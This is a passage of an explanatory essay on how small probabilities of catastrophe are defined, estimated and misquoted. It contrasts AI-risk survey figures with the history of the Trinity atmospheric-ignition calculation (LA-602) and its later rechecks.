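# Small probabilities of catastrophe: how they are estimated, checked, quoted and misquoted

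## What a small probability of catastrophe can mean

People who estimate the probability of a global catastrophe try to put a number on the chance that some event, often an accident with a new technology, will destroy humanity or do it lasting damage. Physicists have argued over such numbers since the 1940s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now give them in surveys and interviews. The oldest well-known case concerns Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Writers still quote a figure of three in a million for the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Yet Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the bomb project, rejected the idea of giving a probability at all. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in a letter in the 1970s, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the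 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Some of that dispute is about physics, but much of it arises because people use "probability" for several different numbers that are written the same way.

Scientists write three in a million (0.000003, or 0.0003%) as 3 × 10⁻⁶, where the exponent −6 means that the decimal point moves six places to the left. Dividing 1 by a probability gives the X in "1 in X". Since 1 ÷ 0.000003 is about 333,000, three in a million is roughly 1 in 333,000. It is easy to confuse three in a million with one in three million, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, or nine times smaller. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the Trinity figure as one in three million. A risk of 5%, a figure often quoted for AI, is 5 × 10⁻², or 1 in 20, which is nearly 17,000 times as large as three in a million.

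### Five kinds of number

The chance of rain can illustrate all five. An *observed frequency* comes from counting. If rain fell on 9 of the last 30 days, its observed frequency is 30%. Counts exist for a few of the hazards that could end life on Earth, but not for ignition of the atmosphere. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) mentions good direct measurements of how often asteroid impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur.

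A *point estimate* is a single figure for the probability of an event, usually produced by a model. For example, the weather service feeds today's measurements into its computers and gets a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) stress that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. A flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is an *argument error*, and the estimate does not include the chance of one.

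An *upper bound* on a probability is a value that someone argues the probability does not exceed. The true probability may be far lower, or zero. A friend who puts the chance of rain at 30% "at the very most" is giving an upper bound. Physicists produced upper bounds around 2000, when some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that would convert everything they touched. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that this argument relies on something astronomers have not seen, and that they would not have seen it if the risk were zero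 either.

Kent also pointed out that the three physicists had misread their own bound. They had written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is fifty million ten-year runs, and at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run, the bound on the probability of catastrophe reaches 1, which excludes nothing.

An *acceptance threshold* is the highest probability of disaster at which someone says they would still go ahead. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities how likely rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was between 51% and 56%, depending on how people understood the forecast. These answers give no information about the actual chance of rain. The 1959 magazine feature that made the figure of three in a million public also presented it as an acceptance threshold,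 above which the bomb project would have stopped.

Kent cites a threshold set by the UK National Radiological Protection Board, which required that the yearly risk of serious harm to health from a solid nuclear waste site stay below 10⁻⁵, and that operators keep reducing it until it fell below 10⁻⁶. He then asked what limit would be consistent with this for the whole species. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people. The world's population, six billion when he wrote, is roughly a billion times that, so a policy that weighs each life equally should tolerate a yearly risk of killing everyone of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent lists objections to this argument himself, including that it leaves out the benefits of taking the risk. The argument is about how much risk people ought to accept, so it would be the same if strangelets did not exist. The threshold needs to be compared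 with a bound on the actual risk only when somebody has to decide whether to proceed. Kent advises asking then whether one would proceed if the risk were exactly at the bound.

Finally, a *credence* is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. Someone who looks out of the window and says "I'd give rain a 30% chance" is stating a credence. Two people can look at the same sky and reasonably hold different credences. *p(doom)* is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and people often quote theirs without saying which catastrophe they mean or by what date.

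The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three main concepts of probability: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is (their credence), and a physical chance that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as the chance of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year. Bethe's remark makes most sense as a statement about physical chance. In his view no bomb could bring air to the conditions for a self-sustaining reaction, so there were no odds to work out. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the technical report on the question. The report's central number is accordingly not a probability but a *safety factor*, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained in heated air. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Someone who had not seen the calculations, or who wondered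 whether they contained a mistake, could still sensibly have had a credence above zero that a bomb would set off such a reaction.

### What a complete statement needs

A percentage can also mislead when people aren't told what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the same 750 people what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, at least a little rain follows on 3 days out of 10. Two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. One young woman in Athens said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." The researchers blame the forecast's missing *reference class*, the set of cases the percentage refers to, which left people to supply their own.

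There are no past human extinctions to count, so anyone estimating the probability of one has little choice but to imagine a class of similar cases. A weather service can rely on its records to define the event, the period and the conditions, and to show where the number came from. Someone who gives a probability of extinction has to state all four. "A 5% risk from AI" only roughly hints at the event and omits the rest.

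*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or control, so it includes futures in which billions of people are alive. Extinction is much narrower. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which no living human remains. Under that definition, a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives, and the collapse of civilization does not imply extinction.

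The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses another threshold, defining a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Today that would be over 800 million deaths. The same panel also considered a far smaller event that still counts as a "risk from AI", an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert (the one in the middle when the answers are put in order) gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050.

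An estimate of the risk from AI needs a rule for which catastrophes count as "from" AI. Assuming rapid progress in AI, the median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. Some forecasters who assigned AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Someone who counts a war fought with AI-guided weapons as a risk from AI will give a higher number than someone who does not, even if they agree about everything else.

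Period and conditions are easiest to see side by side. These are the median expert's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026, for an AI-related catastrophe of the size just defined:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

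The 5% figure fills one cell of six, and in another column it would describe a different danger. A 5% risk spread evenly over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 is about 0.2% a year, or 1 in 470. Spread over a century, it is about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 1,950. Some questions give no end date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers explains that one version of the extinction question included the words "within a hundred years" and others did not. A 5% chance within a century means at least a 5% chance overall, but a 5% chance overall could mean a much smaller chance within a century.

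The rows of the table hold *conditional* probabilities, each of which assumes that something else has happened. Mathematicians write P(catastrophe | rapid) for the probability of catastrophe given rapid progress. To get a figure without the assumption, a forecaster has to weight each scenario by how likely it is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow)

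Suppose one person puts the risk for 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely, and rules out anything in between. That person's overall estimate is 5% × 0.5 + 1% × 0.5 = 3%. A journalist who quotes the 5% without the "if" overstates that estimate by two-thirds.

The last thing to check is the source, which includes who gave the number, how they arrived at it, and, for a group, which average is reported. Asking people for a probability, including the choice of wording and answer format, is called *elicitation*. Estimates of "the risk from AI" vary enough that a writer can find a low or a high one by choosing whom to quote. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*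 (2026) reports that the median answer to one of their questions, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. It also reports a mean of 50.5% for the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% when 241 language models answered the researchers' question.

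The 5% in the table is the median estimate from one expert panel in mid-2026. It is an estimate of the probability that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, provided that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030.

### Why the usual check fails

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 200 days can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. If there were about 60, the forecasts were well *calibrated*, meaning the stated probabilities matched how often the event happened. The forecaster can be wrong about any single day and still be well calibrated.

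Human extinction has not happened, so every forecaster has a count of zero to work from. Nobody can rerun the century a few hundred times to see how often it ends badly, and a single outcome is little evidence of which estimate was right. The world survived the Trinity nuclear test, as people who put the risk at zero or three in a million would have expected, but even someone who put it at one in ten would have given survival a 90% chance.

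The remaining difficulty is that extinction would leave nobody to record it, so even a very long record of survival is unreliable evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom argue that we can't infer that planet-killing events are rare from the nearly four billion years that life on Earth has lasted. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived so far, however often other planets perish. If some cosmic process sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few survivors would still find that life on their planet had an equally long history.

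Tegmark and Bostrom get around this problem by using evidence that does not depend on Earth's own survival. For instance, astronomers would have noticed if other planets in the solar system had collapsed into black holes, and none have. For disasters that would strike without visible warning, they use the date of Earth's formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, because if sterilizing events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events happen at most about once per billion years. This bound covers natural catastrophes, but it covers accelerator accidents only to the extent that similar collisions happen more often in nature than in experiments. Tegmark and Bostrom say that it does not apply in general to disasters that become possible only once people have built the technology.

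### Reasoned and rhetorical probabilities

If nobody can score the forecasts, readers have to look at how a figure was produced. A *reasoned probability* has a stated event, period and conditions, and a derivation that others can inspect and revise in light of evidence. A *rhetorical probability* is used to express an attitude or to persuade, and no derivation fixes its size. People often use rhetorical probabilities harmlessly. For example, someone who is "99% sure" of having locked the door would have meant the same by 98%.

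Decimals and exponents don't show whether a figure was reasoned or rhetorical, and either kind may be accurate or wrong. Kent found nothing in the ignition report from which anyone could derive the figure of three in a million. Bethe, whom he consulted through an intermediary in 2000, suggested that the physicist Arthur Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

Many AI figures fall between the two definitions. The forecasts in the table have a stated event, dates and conditions, and the panel members wrote down their reasons, which others can dispute. But it is hard to see how such reasons could justify 5% and rule out 3% or 8%. AI Impacts acknowledges this about its own surveys. It asks readers to treat the researchers' answers as rough estimates, and argues that they are worth collecting because a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on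 a guess.

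## The calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the air came from early work on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, in which light nuclei collide and merge. Positively charged nuclei repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at great speed, which in a gas requires an extremely high temperature. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller spent the next decade trying to build a weapon on that principle.

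### From Berkeley to Trinity

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, invited a few theoretical physicists to Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski were among them. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023), tradition has it that the group quickly decided an atomic bomb was feasible and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb.

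Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe recalled the conversation in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2023) printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. If an atomic bomb could ignite a vessel of deuterium, Teller reasoned, it might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air collide and turn into carbon and oxygen, releasing a lot of energy. The reaction in the vessel would stop when the deuterium ran out, but in the open air each layer that reacted might heat the next one enough to react as well, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

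Bethe said that Oppenheimer "got quite excited". Oppenheimer took the train to Chicago to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory there responsible for producing plutonium. Wiescher and Langanke note that Compton was also the leading expert on how light scatters and how very hot air cools, and the answer turned out to depend on both. The two men talked it over at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. By Compton's later account, they concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that a bomb could not start a runaway reaction in the air.

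Meanwhile, Bethe studied the problem. He had already worked out which fusion reactions power the stars, so he knew how to estimate whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their repulsion. He found it "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller was soon convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he returned. Bethe thought that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

Bethe gave this account from memory almost fifty years later, and he had won the argument he was describing. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan printed with the interview, suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down how much effort and concern there had been in 1945. Bethe's estimate also rested on theory, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

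Little is known about the later calculations made before the Trinity test. Bethe recalled that Konopinski wrote "one or two very good papers" on the problem with another physicist. Konopinski and Teller apparently produced a report in 1943, but historians have found only references to it. In October 1945, three months after Trinity, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier, but he had also worked on the calculations and did not describe the risk at Trinity as zero.

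People at the test had different views of the risk. Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which his colleagues took as a joke. Bethe said that ignition never crossed his mind that morning, and that he was worried about whether the bomb's initiator would work. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, later wrote that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

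### The energy budget of hot air

The fullest surviving version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, usually known as LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so the decision to go ahead with the test can't have rested on it, although much of the reasoning is probably older.

The three physicists compared how fast heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. A nuclear fire could spread only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it, so the safety factor (the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain) would have to be below 1.

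Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew few of the quantities they needed, so their policy was to go on "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". If the reaction still lost more energy than it produced under these assumptions, the real net loss would be larger.

Nitrogen was the obvious fuel, since it makes up most of the air and the other common nuclei, such as oxygen and carbon, are much more stable and yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can merge into a single silicon nucleus, but this happens rarely, and part of the energy leaves as gamma rays, which don't help keep the reaction going. The most energetic of the other outcomes produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. An MeV is a million electronvolts, while burning an atom in an ordinary fire releases only a few electronvolts. The outcome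 Teller had first described, which produces carbon and oxygen, releases about 10.5 MeV. The report assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV.

The next quantity was how often the nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a *cross section*, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements for nitrogen, so they took the area that the nuclei would cover if they were solid balls, 2 barns, and assumed that every hit produced a reaction.

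They tried this in two versions. In the more realistic one, the target is the full 2 barns only for nuclei that collide with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, about 8.6 MeV. Slower nuclei can still occasionally fuse through quantum tunnelling. The odds, which the physicist George Gamow had shown how to calculate, shrink very fast as the energy drops. In the more alarming version, the target is 2 barns at any speed, as if the repulsion did not exist.

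With these assumptions the gain takes one line to calculate. For each nitrogen nucleus,

energy gained per second = ½ × N × σ × v × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per reaction. The ½ is there because two nuclei share each reaction. Physicists often state temperature as an energy too, and a gas at 10 MeV has nuclei approaching each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, 6% of the speed of light. Multiplying N, σ and v gives about 150,000 reactions per second, or one every 7 microseconds for each nucleus. The gain is then about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. At other temperatures it varies with the square root, as 0.42 × √T, with T in MeV.

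"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers other possible fuels. An explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen. But a hydrogen nucleus and a nitrogen nucleus make a smaller target than two nitrogen nuclei, about 1 barn, and the paper concludes that these reactions could not add much. The fragments from one fusion might also hit fresh nitrogen and set off more reactions, as neutrons do in a fission bomb. Some measurements were available for these collisions, and the cross sections peaked at around an eighth of a barn.

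At these temperatures, the electrons have come loose from their atoms. Each time a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, a process called *bremsstrahlung* (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region.

Electrons radiate more when they are hotter, so the rate of energy loss depends on their temperature. The authors again chose the assumption that made ignition more likely, which was that all the fusion energy goes to the nuclei first and reaches the electrons only through collisions. Under this assumption, the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei and radiate less. For each temperature of the nuclei, the authors then found the electron temperature at which the electrons radiated energy as fast as they received it, and used it to calculate the rate of loss.

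The calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. When the air is relatively cool, hardly any nuclei overcome their mutual repulsion, and the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. As the temperature rises, more collisions cause reactions and the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, falls. It reaches its minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, where the gain is 1.3 MeV per microsecond and the loss is about 2.1. The paper's abstract calls this decline the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

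A factor of 1.6 leaves little room for a mistake in the cross section. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so if the true value had been 3.2 barns instead of 2, gains and losses would have been equal at 10 MeV. Physicists on the bomb project had recently been surprised by how large another cross section was. In 1943 a group at Purdue University measured how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. One member recalled that Bethe "for a time" did not believe the results. Chadwick and colleagues recount that by 1946 Los Alamos had found this cross section to be a hundred times that of deuterium with itself at the energies that mattered. The cause was a *resonance*, an energy at which a given pair of nuclei reacts far more readily than usual. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that they would like a better measurement for nitrogen.

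### How much air, and how hot

The safety factor of 1.6 applies to air already heated to 10 MeV. The rest of the argument is about whether anything could heat air to that temperature.

The dangerous temperature, 10 MeV, is about 116 billion kelvin, more than 7,000 times the temperature at the centre of the Sun (about 15 million kelvin). Bethe put the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, about a fifteenth of the temperature at the Sun's centre.

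The hot region would also have to be large. If it were too small, the alpha particles would escape before passing on their energy, and the reaction would lose the heat it produced. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that an alpha particle from nitrogen fusion would travel about 57 metres through air, and took that as the radius of the smallest sphere that could sustain the reaction.

Such a sphere holds around 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV the average nucleus has 15 MeV of energy, so the nuclei alone need 6 × 10³² MeV, and the electrons need some more. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concludes that a bomb would have to use up some 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if it worked perfectly and all its energy heated the air. The paper estimates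 that at most 1% of the energy would heat the air, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" describes a hydrogen bomb as more dangerous in this respect than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. It also covers the case in which nitrogen mostly turns into carbon and oxygen. Those heavier fragments stop sooner, so the bomb would only have to heat a sphere of about 7 metres, which holds over 500 times less air. Such a bomb would be easier to build, but the reaction yields less energy, so the safety factor is correspondingly higher and the fire would be harder to sustain.

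A last source of energy loss appears only in a large fire. X-rays leaving a small ball of hot air mostly escape without hitting anything. In a bigger ball, many of them collide with electrons on the way out, and an X-ray that hits a very fast electron gains energy. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton. The radiation then carries off energy faster, and the effect grows with the burning region. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that it would become important within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

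In keeping with their policy, they left out several other effects that would have made ignition harder. For example, air at such temperatures would expand violently and cool.

### "Impossible" and "unreasonable to expect"

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" states at the start of its abstract that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", whatever the temperature. A few lines later, it states that reaching the dangerous temperature is "impossible" without bombs far larger than those then under consideration, and that even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

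"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is more cautious on its last page. It says its arguments make it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, and that unlimited spreading is "even less likely". But it leaves open a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations.

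Further work would have been hard to justify if ignition was impossible. The paper seems to use "impossible" for single steps of the argument, each of which holds if the physics in that step is right. "Likely" and "unreasonable to expect" describe the overall conclusion, which also depends on the authors having thought of everything. They were fairly sure they had, and said where they might have missed something.

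"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also warns, in a passage that retellings usually omit, that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might be catastrophic for the whole world, through the shock to the ground and the radioactivity. The arithmetic supports this warning. If all the nitrogen within 300 metres of the bomb fused, it would release about 1.5 million megatons, some 30,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. A safety factor that is above 1 from the start rules out this case too, but an argument that relies on Compton scattering to stop the reaction allows it to spread for a while first.

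The official history of Los Alamos, dated April 1947, covers the same calculations without this caution and concludes that the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere was "assured by science and common sense".

### Bethe's public answer

While LA-602 was secret, the public could read another calculation. In the spring of 1946 the US Navy planned to test atomic bombs against ships, one of them under water, and some scientists feared that the ocean might ignite. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that even the best human intellect could not imagine everything that might happen so far into new territory. Bethe (1946) responded to these fears in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, five months before the date on LA-602.

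Bethe started from existing bombs. Most of a bomb's weight is casing, firing mechanism and other inert material, which soaks up heat, so the surrounding air or water gets no hotter than about a million degrees. Stars are much hotter inside (he used 20 million degrees) and contain the same elements. Yet even the reaction between hydrogen and carbon, one of the fastest in an ordinary star, takes several million years to use up the carbon. Bethe calculated that this is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴.

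Many scientists had written to ask him why the stars burn if air and water can't. He answered that the Sun is so big that its radiation takes a very long time to get out, so the centre stays hot. A bomb heats a small volume, which loses its heat to the surroundings at once. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, such a volume would lose at least 10²⁶ times as much energy as it gained.

Bethe's 10²⁶ and the 1.6 in LA-602 are compatible because they apply to different temperatures. Bethe considered the temperature of a star, which is already well above what the air around a bomb reaches. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the worst temperature, whether or not any bomb could produce it. Quoting only the 1.6 makes the test sound like a near miss, and a reader given only the 10²⁶ won't learn that it depends on bombs staying roughly as they were.

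Bethe himself wrote that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before a test. He thought an unknown resonance was the greatest danger in such estimates, but said that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He treated the evidence from stars as only supplementary, because astronomers' knowledge of stellar temperatures itself came from theory. He also allowed that some scientists might see a "remote chance of our concepts of theoretical physics being false at some point". He did not try to estimate the probability of such an argument error.

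### The hydrogen bomb and the missing measurement

In 1951, a year before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the ignition calculation from first principles, using what physicists had learned since 1946. Wellerstein told Horgan that the group found some better ways to approach the problem and reached essentially the same conclusions. Breit presented the work at an Oak Ridge conference in 1952. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected to find any danger, but takes the request as a sign that he thought it worth rechecking.

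At the same time, experimenters began to fill the largest gap in LA-602. Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, has published its own account of the work. Alex Zucker, a young physicist who arrived there in August 1950, built a source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons, so that an accelerator could push the atoms to high speed. The accelerator, a 63-inch cyclotron, took another nine months to design and build inside the magnets of a machine that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then fired nitrogen at nitrogen, measured the cross section, and concluded that it was too small to make ignition a credible threat.

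Wiescher and Langanke report Zucker's recollection that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data were wanted, although the Y-12 account portrays him as bearing a tremendous decision. If he was right, the measurement is more trustworthy, because the people taking the readings had less reason to hope for a particular answer. The result also raised the lowest safety factor above 1.6, because the true cross section was below the 2 barns that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. If it were half as large, for example, the factor would double to 3.2.

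### Livermore's attempts to make it burn

The next full recalculation came in 1975, after a magazine article by the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear. A US energy agency official asked the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller had helped to found, for its view. The laboratory's director replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975).

Better measurements had been available since 1974, when Hanson, Stokstad and colleagues published cross sections for nitrogen on nitrogen at energies near the 8.6 MeV barrier. The values fell off at lower energies as Gamow's theory predicted, with no sign of a hidden resonance. Batzel added that his laboratory knew of no way to reach even a tenth of the temperature required.

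Livermore then simulated the explosion on its computers, using assumptions that favoured ignition. The simulated device released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond and was much lighter for its power than the laboratory believed anyone could build. The programmers used five times the geometric cross section for nitrogen-nitrogen reactions above the barrier, and kept it at 1 barn far below the barrier, where the true value is close to zero. They set the cross sections of all other reactions at ten to a thousand times the measured values. The air around the device lost its heat to radiation almost immediately, and the reactions stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the energy that had started them.

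Unlike LA-602, this run could test whether air would keep burning with a safety factor below 1. If Livermore's geometric cross section was close to the 2 barns used in 1946, multiplying it by five would lower the old safety factor at 10 MeV from 1.6 to about 0.3, and the air ought to burn. In the simulation the burning still died out, because the air did not stay hot enough for long enough. The conclusion now depended on how quickly hot air cools instead of on that narrow margin, and the cross section would have to be wrong by far more than 60% to change it.

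Batzel also gave a simpler argument that needs no cross section. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, then once matter and radiation had reached the same temperature, over 99% of the energy would be in the radiation. That temperature would be under 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million kelvin, which is roughly the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Nitrogen would need to be several thousand times hotter to burn quickly.

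In the ocean, the fuel of concern was deuterium, which occurs naturally in a small fraction of water molecules. Livermore modelled a 500-megaton source in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. Fusion in the water added 0.006% to the source's energy before stopping. At the real concentration, it would have added about 20,000 times less. The reaction did not spread even in a model sea of pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

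Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain fusion reactions. He listed LA-602 as declassified in February 1973. Wiescher and Langanke give 1979, but that can't be right if Batzel cited the declassification in 1975. With either date, people had been quoting a probability of ignition for well over a decade before they could read the calculation.

Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published the laboratory's general treatment in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They asked what it would take for a nuclear detonation to spread through a planet's air or water. They found that no explosion would do this on Earth as it is. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could burn, given a trigger of about 20 million megatons, an energy they called "fantastic". That is about 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961,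 the largest bomb ever exploded. Wellerstein's comments to Horgan misstate the figure as 200 million megatons, apparently because somebody misplaced a decimal point when converting it to teratons.

Knowing what conditions would make the oceans burn is more useful than another negative result, because it shows how far the real world is from those conditions. Most of these checks came from people close to the bomb programme, and several from people close to Teller, which a critic could still object to. The best reply is that university physicists have repeated the cross-section measurements for their own reasons, mostly to understand stars.

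### The view from 2024

The recent reassessment by the nuclear astrophysicists Wiescher and Langanke supports the old conclusion. The air around a bomb reaches a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei collide with far too little energy to overcome their repulsion. The Tsar Bomba, at 50 megatons, was 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity and did not come close to igniting the atmosphere. In an interview for Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher said that air is too thin. Even Venus's atmosphere, about 100 times denser, is less dense than water, and underwater tests did not ignite the sea. He added that during the early tests people "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", and that in hindsight the models and assumptions were pretty good.

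Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller overlooked a reaction with nitrogen. A nuclear explosion releases vast numbers of neutrons, and when one hits a nitrogen nucleus it can produce carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction could never have set the air on fire, so the omission did not weaken their argument. But three able physicists had searched for dangerous nuclear reactions that a bomb might cause in air, and they missed one that altered the whole atmosphere.

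The rechecks did not produce a probability of ignition either, and one cannot be calculated from the safety factor of 1.6 alone. Somebody in 1946 would also have had to estimate the probabilities that the true cross section exceeded 3.2 barns, that a bomb could heat a large enough volume of air to 116 billion degrees, and that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had missed another way for the air to burn. The three men estimated none of these probabilities. They gave a margin and the assumptions it depended on, and later physicists could check each assumption.

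## How "three in a million" became a probability estimate

The public first read the figure of three in a million in 1959, fourteen years after Trinity, in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Writers have since repeated it in a scientific magazine, in popular accounts of the bomb and in the debate over AI. Along the way, a limit on acceptable risk came to be treated as the calculated probability of a disaster, and several writers accidentally made the figure nine times smaller.

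### Buck's article

Arthur Compton described his lakeside talk with Oppenheimer in a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Wiescher and Langanke draw on the memoir, as does the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, but none of them quotes a probability from it. They would have had good reason to quote one if it were there, and Ball credits the three in a million to a later source. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Compton never published the number himself.

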